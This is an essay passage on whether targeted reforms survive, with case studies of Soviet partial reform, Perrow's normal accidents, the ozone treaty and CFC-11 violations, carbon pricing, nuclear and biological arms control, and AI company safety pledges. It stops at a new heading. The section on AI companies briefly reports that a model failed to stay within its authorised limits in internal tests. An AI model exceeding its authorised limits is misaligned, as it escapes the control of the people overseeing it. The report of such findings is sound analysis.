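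Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Reversing the Soviet Economic Collapse*, describe something similar. In Moscow in December 1990, beef cost nearly five times as much on the open market as in state shops, and medicines cost 19 times as much. The head of an oil distribution concern complained that refineries were selling to cooperatives, which resold the oil at three times the state price while the official users went short. Most factories had only one supplier for each input, so a missed delivery could stop production at one factory and then at the factories it supplied. Soviet output fell by 2 per cent in 1990, and in the first quarter of 1991 it was 8 per cent lower than a year earlier.

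The evidence fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. The Soviet government was also printing money quickly while holding official prices down, and Shleifer and Vishny themselves blame the combination. They also think firms were hoarding materials, but on one of their two measures, firms held a slightly smaller stock of inputs relative to output in 1989 than in 1980.

China had also reformed in parts, and its economy grew very fast. Lin, Cai and Li, in *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, report that the government began at the end of 1978 without a well-designed blueprint and proceeded piecemeal, often experimentally. They cite Murphy and colleagues as economists who consider such an approach self-defeating. But Murphy and colleagues say their model also explains why partial reform worked in China, because officials there kept enforcing deliveries to state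 firms and producers could sell only what was left over at free prices. In the example, the sawmill would have had to supply the wagon factory first.

Another explanation, from the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo, is that about 70 per cent of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, a far larger share than in the Soviet Union. A family with its own plot can grow more rice without waiting for a distant factory to send a part. If they were right, partial reform worked better in China partly because its economy was already more modular.

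Diversion can also weaken safety rules. If most companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders but a few do not, someone who wants a dangerous sequence will go to one of those few. The screening then loses much of its value, but it does not make the world more dangerous than before. Partial reform was destructive in the Soviet case, but a government can safely begin with partial reform of this kind and close the gaps later.

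### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow asked whether a failure stays in one part of a system. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

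Perrow thought two features made such accidents likely. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot see or expect. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly follows the last, leaving little time to think. If a system has both features, small failures will eventually combine into a large one, whatever the staff do. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. Complex interactions also require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and it is hard to have both.

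He therefore sorted technologies by how dangerous and how replaceable they were. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted genetic engineering and sea transport, and kept improving others, such as aviation and chemical plants. This would remove much less than Kaczynski proposed, since industrial society would lose only a few technologies.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected that some organisations run such systems for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop one. The political scientist Scott Sagan then tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons, which seemed to support the Berkeley group because no weapon had ever detonated by accident. He found many near misses. During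 the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, probably a bear. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, which its designers had not foreseen, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off before an officer stopped them.

Another critic, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, argued that Perrow's terms were too vague to measure and that his theory explained very few accidents. It arguably did not explain even Three Mile Island, because a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 and nobody had passed on the lesson properly. Perrow agreed that the leak at Bhopal was mostly a case of managers not trying very hard.

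Hopkins seems right about ordinary industrial disasters, where someone usually ignored a warning. Sagan's cases are more worrying for existential risk because one failure could be enough to cause catastrophe. But people can often loosen tight coupling. Taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, as Ord recommends, would give officers hours to discover a false alarm without removing the weapons or the states that own them.

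### Measuring modularity in products

Software engineers can measure coupling more precisely than Perrow could. Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin used a table much like Simon's, with every file of a program along both sides and a mark wherever one file depends on another. They followed the chains of dependence to calculate the average share of files that a change to one file could affect.

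For the web browser Mozilla, which began as a commercial product, the figure was about 17 per cent when its owner released the code to the public in 1998. Developers then reorganised the program to make it easier for volunteers to work on, and the figure fell below 3 per cent. They had made the parts more separable while keeping the browser. This counts against the view that a technology must come as a single block, although Mozilla's developers could rewrite any file they liked, and nobody has that power over an economy.

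Products may also take their structure from the organisations that make them, an idea known as the mirroring hypothesis. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak tested it by comparing pairs of programs that did the same job. In every pair, the program made by a loose community of volunteers was more modular than the one made by a company, sometimes several times more. One explanation is that strangers on different continents have to avoid tangled connections between parts of a program, which colleagues in the same building can keep track of by talking.

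Lyra Colfer and Baldwin later reviewed 142 studies and found that the pattern was common within companies and weaker between them. Open collaborative projects broke it quite often, because people who shared tools and could see one another's work coordinated without belonging to the same organisation. So changing an organisation may change what it builds, but not reliably. None of these studies tested whether modular products are less likely to cause a disaster.

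### Complementarity between institutions

Tests of complementarity are most convincing inside a single firm. Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi studied 36 production lines that finished steel in much the same way. Lines that combined teamwork, training, incentive pay and job security were more productive than traditional ones, while adopting any one of these practices alone made little difference. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, warns that complementarity may also raise barriers to reform in tightly coupled systems. Firms do still change gradually. *Change and Complementarities in the New Competitive Landscape*, a survey of European companies, found that reorganisation between 1992 and 1996 was widespread but not revolutionary.

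Modularity is much harder to test in whole economies. The political scientists Peter Hall and David Soskice divided rich capitalist countries into two types. In liberal economies such as the United States, firms rely mainly on markets to hire workers and raise money. In coordinated ones such as Germany, they rely more on unions, employers' associations and long relationships with banks. If the institutions of each type make one another more effective, countries that mix the two types should do worse.

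Hall and Daniel Gingerich examined 20 rich countries and found that growth was higher where labour relations and corporate finance followed the same pattern, whichever pattern that was. Lane Kenworthy used other measures of coherence and found little sign that consistent countries had better growth or employment. Denmark is an obvious difficulty for the theory because it has prospered with a mixed system. Its employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, as in a liberal economy, but it also has strong unions and a large public training system.

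This disagreement may never be settled, because there are only about 20 countries to compare and they differ in dozens of ways. The evidence is too limited to show that a country has to accept or reject capitalism as a package. The tests also concern growth and jobs, and a country could have a badly matched economy and excellent laboratory inspection, or the reverse.

### Making the world more modular

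If disasters spread along connections, people could try to survive them by having fewer connections. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, propose a network of self-sufficient communities with their own food, power and computing, so that a failure elsewhere could not reach them. They do not estimate the cost or test the idea, and they expect today's global supply chains to produce the equipment. A community built this way could run independently from day to day, but it would need those supply chains again when its batteries wore out.

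Modularity still helps against some hazards. Suppose the world consists of ten regions, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of collapsing in a century. The chance that at least one collapses is about 40 per cent, but the chance that all ten do is only about one in ten trillion. People from the surviving regions could eventually resettle the rest.

That tiny number understates the risk, because some hazards, such as severe climate change or a pathogen deliberately released in several places, would reach every region however well separated they are. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a hazard, the chance that all ten regions collapse is also about 1 in 1,000. Modularity is therefore most useful against failures that start in one place and spread through trade, travel or shared machinery.

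Connections between systems can spread failures, but they can also save lives. In August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Quebec was largely unaffected because it connects to its neighbours through equipment that does not pass on such disturbances. Texas, which also has a mostly separate grid, escaped the blackout. But when extreme cold shut down many of Texas's power stations in February 2021, the state could import very little electricity, and more than 200 people died. Stronger links would have helped only partly, because its neighbours were also short of power.

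Self-sufficiency would be expensive even in good years. Some industries need a world market to exist. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, so ten self-sufficient regions would need nine more such companies or have to manage with older chips. Many medicines also depend on a world market. A region too small to make vaccines would be safer from imported diseases but less able to fight any that got in.

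Societies usually lose less by staying connected and preparing to separate in an emergency. Since 2019, large British banks have had to keep ordinary customers' deposits in a legally separate unit, so that losses in investment banking are less likely to spread to them. New Zealand closed its border to most travellers in March 2020 and had very few Covid-19 deaths until most people had been vaccinated. It kept importing goods throughout, including the vaccines, which it could not have made in time. Both are targeted reforms that did not require a society to give up trade.

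Planned separation has to work quickly, though. Closing a border three weeks after a virus arrives achieves much less, and a government may hesitate because closing it is costly and the alarm may be false.

Permanent separation, as in Hanson's dozen isolated regions, could also make some dangers more likely. Regions that traded little and admitted few visitors would know less about one another's laboratories and weapons, and inspectors would find it harder to get in.

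## Whether targeted reforms last

Even when people can reform one part of society by itself, the rest may later undo the change. Venkatesh expects this to happen to reforms that protect future people, because owners will keep attacking those reforms. Craig expects rivalry between states to defeat arms control. Several reforms are now old enough to test these predictions.

The results of a reform can outlast the reform itself, but they don't always. Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after it took effect, and emissions from the country's power stations soon rose again. The United States and Russia have let most of their arms treaties lapse, but the warheads they dismantled remain dismantled.

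### How the ozone treaty changed incentives

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. That might not have been an existential catastrophe, but it would have harmed people and crops everywhere.

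In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed to end it completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing countries. The chemical industry stayed in private hands, states stayed independent, and people kept buying refrigerators.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made staying out expensive. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not buy products containing CFCs from them. Suppose a country would save $20 million a year by staying out, but earns $50 million a year in profit from exporting refrigerators. If members make up 30 per cent of its export market, staying out costs it only $15 million, so it stays out. Once members make up more than 40 per cent, it does better to join, and by joining it raises the cost of staying out for the remaining non-members. Every country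 in the United Nations eventually joined.

Developing countries also got money from the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory.

The phase-out schedule gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes, since they knew when their customers would have to buy them. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed regulation in the early 1980s. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits, partly because it feared American rules that would not bind its foreign rivals. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements. A company that holds back alone tends to lose business to its competitors, but here every producer faced the same limits.

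The treaty was also an unusually good bargain. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the United States would have gained even by acting alone. Some of the people at risk were also alive and able to vote, so the treaty is weaker evidence about reforms that benefit only future people.

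Governments have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). In the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the treaty's international panel of scientists expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. More recently, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that researchers expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s.

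The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite measurements began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica that trapped cold air. Newman estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much ozone-depleting gas as in 2000.

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The first reform therefore moved some of the harm from the ozone layer to the climate. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on a correction, but they could use the institutions they already had. In 2016 they amended the treaty in Kigali to cut the use of HFCs by 80 per cent by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The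 Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### The factories that broke the ban

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, an American government agency, announced that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although the Montreal Protocol had banned nearly all production since 2010. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* puts emissions at about 59,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2016, 25 per cent above the average for 2002 to 2012. Later measurements traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

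China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise the penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. A crackdown on producers followed, and world CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty, and Montzka said the treaty "appears to have passed" the test.

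The damage seems to have been small. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* finds that the extra CFC-11 had very little effect on ozone up to that point. If factories put most of the CFC-11 they made into foam, which releases it slowly, they would have made about six times as much as the extra emissions, and the ozone layer could take about two years longer to recover.

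The CFC-11 case is good evidence that a reform can survive cheating, but the circumstances were favourable. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could detect it at remote stations without anyone's permission. The Chinese government did not need CFC-11 for national security and lost little by shutting the producers down. Even so, the violation went on for several years before anyone reported it, and in 2022 the treaty's scientific panel concluded that it could not tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, because the gaps in the data were too large.

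### Growth through an exemption

Legal production now seems to be a bigger problem for the ozone layer than the illegal factories were. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals. Its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would leak and that feedstock use would decline. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), however, use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now leaks. Emissions are therefore roughly nineteen times what they would have been if use had stayed level and only 0.5 per cent had leaked.

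Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, calculate that these emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. Susan Solomon, who helped discover what caused the ozone hole, calls feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*.

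In 2006, scientists expected ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to fall back to their 1980 level by 2049. By 2022, the expected date had already slipped to 2066. University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change partly to better estimates of how long the chemicals last and partly to leaks from feedstocks and old equipment.

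The treaty does not control some chemicals that also carry chlorine into the stratosphere, such as the industrial solvent dichloromethane. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that dichloromethane emissions at their 2019 level could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer by about five years, compared with no emissions.

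Critics of targeted reform can fairly cite this, because a growing industry expanded through gaps in the treaty without anyone having to repeal it. But a delay of a few years does much less harm than the treaty prevented, and governments could narrow the exemption or require factories to capture the leaks without ending industrial production.

They would need money and measurements to do it. At their November 2026 meeting, members approved $695 million for the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and little more than half the lowest of the main estimates of need from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The World Meteorological Organization warns that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone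 layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Once a treaty seems to have solved a problem, it may be hard to keep funding the people who check whether it has.

### Carbon pricing and its repeals

Carbon dioxide is much harder to control than CFCs because most of the world's energy still comes from fossil fuels. A carbon price makes polluters pay for each tonne they emit, through a tax or a market in permits, while owners keep their firms and decide how to respond. In a 2024 systematic review, Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. At least 17 of the schemes had cut emissions substantially, mostly at low prices. The cuts brought emissions 5 to 21 per cent below what they would otherwise have been, or 4 to 15 per cent after the researchers corrected for journals'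 preference for striking results.

Annika Stechemesser and colleagues, also in 2024, examined about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They used statistical methods to find sudden falls in emissions, then checked which policies had come into force at the time. They found 63 large falls, which together cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Most followed a combination of policies. Subsidies and bans often achieved little alone but worked alongside a carbon price, an example of complementarity. Britain combined a minimum carbon price with support for renewable energy and a date for ending coal power. Coal produced about 40 per cent of the country's electricity in 2012, and the last coal-fired station closed in 2024.

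The count of 63 falls in emissions from 1,500 policies may undercount the successes, because the method would miss a policy that cut emissions gradually. The small size of the total reduction is more worrying. The world emitted about 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), so even the higher figure for the reduction is about 3 per cent of one year's emissions. According to the United Nations report that the newspaper describes, warming is expected to reach 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and then make similar efforts.

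Climate policies have also been easier to undo than the ozone treaty. Besides Australia's repeal, Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers' fuel in 2025, and the United States has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets. Other policies have lasted, including Sweden's carbon tax, in place since 1991, and the European Union's permit market, which has run since 2005.

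Venkatesh's account fits Australia fairly well, since mining companies campaigned hard against climate policy there. It fits Canada less well. The carbon charge on ordinary drivers and households there became so unpopular that the governing party dropped it before an election, although most households got more back in rebates than they paid directly. The country kept its carbon price on large industrial polluters, roughly the reverse of what one would expect if owners decided everything. A carbon charge on drivers would still need their support in a democratic economy without capitalists.

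Rivalry among states is another obstacle. The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya ended without its main political decision because countries couldn't agree on whether to mention moving away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, mostly blame the European Union, which insisted on the wording. Their publisher, Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries. Those countries also objected to other parts of the European position, including its charge on imports from countries with weaker carbon pricing. The charge resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, but European governments imposed it without the agreement of the countries it affects.

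### Whether growth and emissions can separate in time

Some critics think these policies will always be too weak while economies keep growing. They accept that a country's emissions can fall while its economy grows, which is called absolute decoupling, but doubt that this can happen fast enough.

Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel tested this in 2023 with data from 36 rich countries. They counted the emissions caused by what people in each country consumed, so a country could not improve its record by moving its factories abroad. Between 2013 and 2019, eleven of the countries cut these emissions while their economies grew. At the same rates, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 per cent. By then they would have emitted 27 times their fair share of what the world could still emit while limiting warming to 1.5°C. Vogel and Hickel concluded that rich countries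 should stop pursuing growth and scale down less necessary production.

That result depends partly on the standard used, which divides the remaining emissions equally among the world's people and so leaves very little for countries that already emit a lot. Even if this division is fair, a country that exceeded its share would not necessarily show that decoupling had failed. The rates also come from a period when most carbon prices were low, so they are weak evidence of what stronger policies could do.

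Since then, decoupling has become more common. A 2025 analysis by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, found that countries producing 46 per cent of world output had cut their consumption-based emissions while their economies grew since the Paris Agreement of 2015. But it counts countries however slowly their emissions fell, so it doesn't assess the speed of the cuts, as Vogel and Hickel did.

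The 2026 United Nations figures allow a rough test. To follow the path with the least overshoot of 1.5°C, the world must cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, or about 5.8 per cent a year. Countries' latest pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent, or at most 1.6 per cent a year. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year while emissions stay level, roughly as they did between 2024 and 2025, emissions per dollar of output fall by about 2.9 per cent a year. The table shows how fast emissions per dollar would have to fall instead.

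| Growth of the world economy | Required yearly fall in emissions per dollar of output |
|---|---|
| 3% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 6.7% |
| 0% | 5.8% |

Growth makes the task harder, but if it stopped and nothing else changed, emissions would fall at only half the necessary rate. Hickel would reply that he wants to cut the most polluting production first, not freeze the economy as it is. That could reduce emissions faster, but governments would have to impose the cuts on voters and owners who have resisted much smaller ones.

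There is also little evidence about how such a plan would work. In 2024, the economists Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh reviewed 561 studies of degrowth and judged that almost 90 per cent offered opinions rather than analysis. Van den Bergh suggests ignoring growth and judging climate policies by their effect on emissions and wellbeing. This seems sensible, since a strict carbon limit would work whether or not the economy grew.

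### Warheads after the treaties

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83 per cent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,200 in January 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. About 9,600 of the remaining warheads were in military stockpiles, and the rest were waiting to be dismantled.

The United States and the Soviet Union began the reductions while they were still rivals. Under a 1987 treaty, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors from each side watched the other do it. Many of the later cuts followed the end of the Cold War and then of the Soviet Union, so arms control cannot explain all of them. A large change in the surrounding structure helped, although sovereign states with nuclear weapons remained.

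The treaties have not lasted as well as the cuts. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, and the 1987 treaty ended in 2019, after the Americans accused Russia of breaking it. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspectors made 328 visits before the Covid-19 pandemic stopped them in 2020. The visits never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

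New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Such a promise gives neither side the right to inspect the other, and Russia can withdraw it at any time. Both countries also have stored warheads that they could put back on missiles.

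Still, rebuilding anything like the arsenals of 1986 would take years and a great deal of money. A reform that removes existing weapons is therefore somewhat harder for later governments to reverse. This applies only to the countries that took part, though. China never accepted such limits, and its arsenal had grown to about 600 warheads by 2025.

These treaties also avoided the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because they let each side keep nuclear weapons. Secretly adding 50 warheads to a permitted 1,550 deployed warheads enlarges a state's arsenal by about 3 per cent, whereas hiding 50 after both sides have agreed to have none gives it a monopoly. States can therefore accept imperfect inspection of large arsenals more readily than of a complete ban.

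Other restraints have held better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and most others have promised never to acquire them by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty can fail too, as it did when North Korea withdrew and built a bomb.

We can't tell from this how much the danger has fallen, because the chance of nuclear war depends on crises, alliances and false alarms as well as on the number of weapons. And 12,200 warheads are still enough to destroy every large city. The cuts probably did more to limit the damage from the worst possible war than to make a war less likely.

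### The ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not set up a body to check whether they obey. The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start, though it was one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain.

In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to make medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons from diseases such as plague and anthrax, while the army worked on smallpox. At its largest, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, by which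 time it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about seventeen years.

Some people who worked on the programme said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but nobody could prove it to them through inspections. Without checks, even a government that would prefer to obey a ban may break it because it expects others to do so.

In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of biodefence programmes and companies without catching violators. The American drug industry had also opposed routine visits by inspectors. This fits Venkatesh's prediction that owners will resist safeguards, although the government also had military reasons for rejecting the draft.

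Chemical companies, by contrast, supported the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and helped to design its inspections, partly because they wanted to keep their legal trade free of suspicion. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. A few states hid weapons or made new ones, but the treaty has still removed far more weapons than the biological convention could ever verify. Owners do not always oppose inspection, so a reformer needs to ask what they would lose by it.

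A treaty on biology would also be harder to check. A country that wants chemical weapons needs tonnes of material, whereas a few frozen vials are enough to grow a large supply of a pathogen. The equipment for growing it is much the same as the equipment for making vaccines.

### Promises by AI companies

Some critics of capitalism point to artificial intelligence as a recent case of competition leading a company to weaken its safety commitments. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what one would expect from Venkatesh's story about Alphabet.

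Then, in September, its rival OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. So a company under strong competition can still hold a product back. But OpenAI gave up less than Anthropic's old pledge would have required, because it could keep selling its other models and continue its research. An unreliable product might also have driven customers away.

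Both companies could change course without anyone's permission. The day after the report, six technology companies, including these two, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which was also voluntary. The ozone treaty suggests that firms find restraint easier when a rule binds their competitors too, but neither a company's own pledge nor a voluntary accord binds them.

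### What the lasting reforms had in common

The cases differ on several points that seem to affect whether a reform lasts.

| Case | Substitutes | Number of producers | Checking | How well it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Fairly cheap | A few large companies | Air samples reveal cheating | Very well, with leaks |
| Carbon dioxide | Getting cheaper, but uneven | Billions of users | Fuel sales are fairly easy to count | Unevenly, with several repeals |
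| Nuclear warheads | None that governments trust | Nine states | Good while inspections continued | The cuts have lasted better than the treaties |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Potentially thousands of laboratories | None | Broken in secret for about 17 years |
| Advanced AI | Few | A few leading companies | Limited | Some pledges lasted only a few years |

Cheap substitutes seem to matter most to whether a reform lasts, because they reduce the reward for breaking or repealing the rule. Solar panels now cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010, which makes it easier to replace coal even where governments have weakened climate policy. Having few producers also helps, but it is not enough. Nuclear weapons have very few producers, who value them more than almost anything else.

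Checking helps only if someone acts on the result. China closed its illegal factories partly because it had accepted the ozone treaty and had its reputation to protect. A government that saw its survival at stake might have ignored the same evidence. Reforms are also more likely to last if countries that stay outside them lose trade, as under the Montreal Protocol, and if some powerful people profit from the reform and will defend it.

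By these standards, a complete ban on dangerous biological research looks fragile, since many laboratories could break it and inspectors would struggle to notice. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is more promising. Relatively few companies make most of the world's long sequences, screening is cheap, and a government could test a company by placing a suspicious order. These advantages may not last, because benchtop DNA printers could let scientists avoid the companies. A government would then have to regulate the printers while few firms still made them.

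Five cases are too few to establish general laws, especially since some are well known because they so clearly succeeded or failed. But they count against the claim that capitalism or sovereign states always undo targeted reform. They also suggest that reform is least reliable for the weapons and technologies that powerful groups want most. This is a serious problem because those weapons and technologies cause much of the existential risk.

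### Why survival so far is weak evidence

A reform can last for decades without anyone knowing whether it prevents the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Scientists can tell whether the Montreal Protocol works by measuring ozone every year, but they have no such test for a safeguard against an event that might happen once in centuries.

Suppose a government introduces a safeguard that it thinks has an even chance of working. A working safeguard would cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and a useless one would leave it unchanged. Society would have about a 96 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for forty years with a working safeguard, but still a 67 per cent chance with a useless one. Forty safe years should therefore raise the government's confidence that the safeguard works only from 50 to about 59 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 325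 safe years.

Evidence about preventing extinction is even weaker, because nobody would be left to record a failure. Any society that looks back on its history will find that it has survived, even if only by luck. The same limits would apply to a society that had replaced capitalism or merged its states, so forty years without a catastrophe would be little proof that the new arrangement was safe.

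People can learn more from smaller failures. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker, a year after the last natural case. Most laboratories then destroyed their samples or gave them up, and since the 1980s only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the virus. No outbreak has followed. But in 2014 a scientist clearing out a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of it, and tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow.

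## What has happened when large structures were removed

The officials who found those smallpox vials could send them to a secure laboratory because the government that owned the storage room was still working. When a large structure ends, there may be nobody left to secure such material. Most of the evidence about this danger comes from countries where a state, an economic system or a ruling party ended within a few years. In Western Europe, by contrast, governments gave up some of their independence slowly and on purpose.

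### Nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union

By the end of 1991 the Communist Party had lost power, central planning had broken down, and the Soviet Union had split into fifteen countries. Its nuclear arsenal, the largest in the world, was spread over four of them. According to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), 3,429 strategic warheads, the kind that long-range missiles and bombers carry, were outside Russia. Ukraine alone had about 1,900, the world's third-largest arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*.

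That December the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, warned on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 warheads and kept control of 99 per cent of them, 250 could still go missing. As far as anyone knows, no warheads went missing.

One reason is that Russia was ready to replace the Soviet state. It took over the Soviet seat at the United Nations and the command of the missile forces, and the other new states agreed in 1991 that it should have all the warheads, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The smaller battlefield weapons had reached Russia by May 1992. The strategic weapons took longer, partly because the states holding them could use them to bargain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Belarus Special Weapons* describes how Belarus had 81 long-range missiles and its parliament stalled while it sought international guarantees. Ukraine held out for economic aid, security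 assurances and reactor fuel made from the warheads' uranium. The Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance* dates the last transfers to April 1995 for Kazakhstan, June 1996 for Ukraine and November 1996 for Belarus.

American money helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which two senators proposed in 1991 and which began with $400 million a year. By May 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate 7,616 warheads and destroy 926 long-range missiles, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the number of warheads around 1994 as 13,300. The programme had also improved security at 24 weapons storage sites and destroyed over 4,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Its work in biology was less complete, since it had secured fewer than 60 per cent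 of its target laboratories.

The scorecard comes from the agency that ran the programme, and Russia had to make many of these cuts under treaties anyway. The programme also cannot be the reason the battlefield weapons were returned safely, because their return was finished before the programme had spent much money. But it paid for work that a nearly bankrupt Russian government would probably have postponed.

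It is hard to tell how much of the outcome was luck. If each of the 3,429 warheads had run an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of going missing, the chance of losing none would have been only about 3 per cent. So either the guards kept the risk much lower than that, or the main danger was an event that would have released many warheads at once. A CIA analysis from September 1991 points to the second explanation, because it judged the controls generally adequate unless there was a major crisis such as a countrywide civil war. Yugoslavia, another communist federation, broke up in the same decade in wars that killed more than 100,000 people, but it had no nuclear weapons.

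### Materials and scientists

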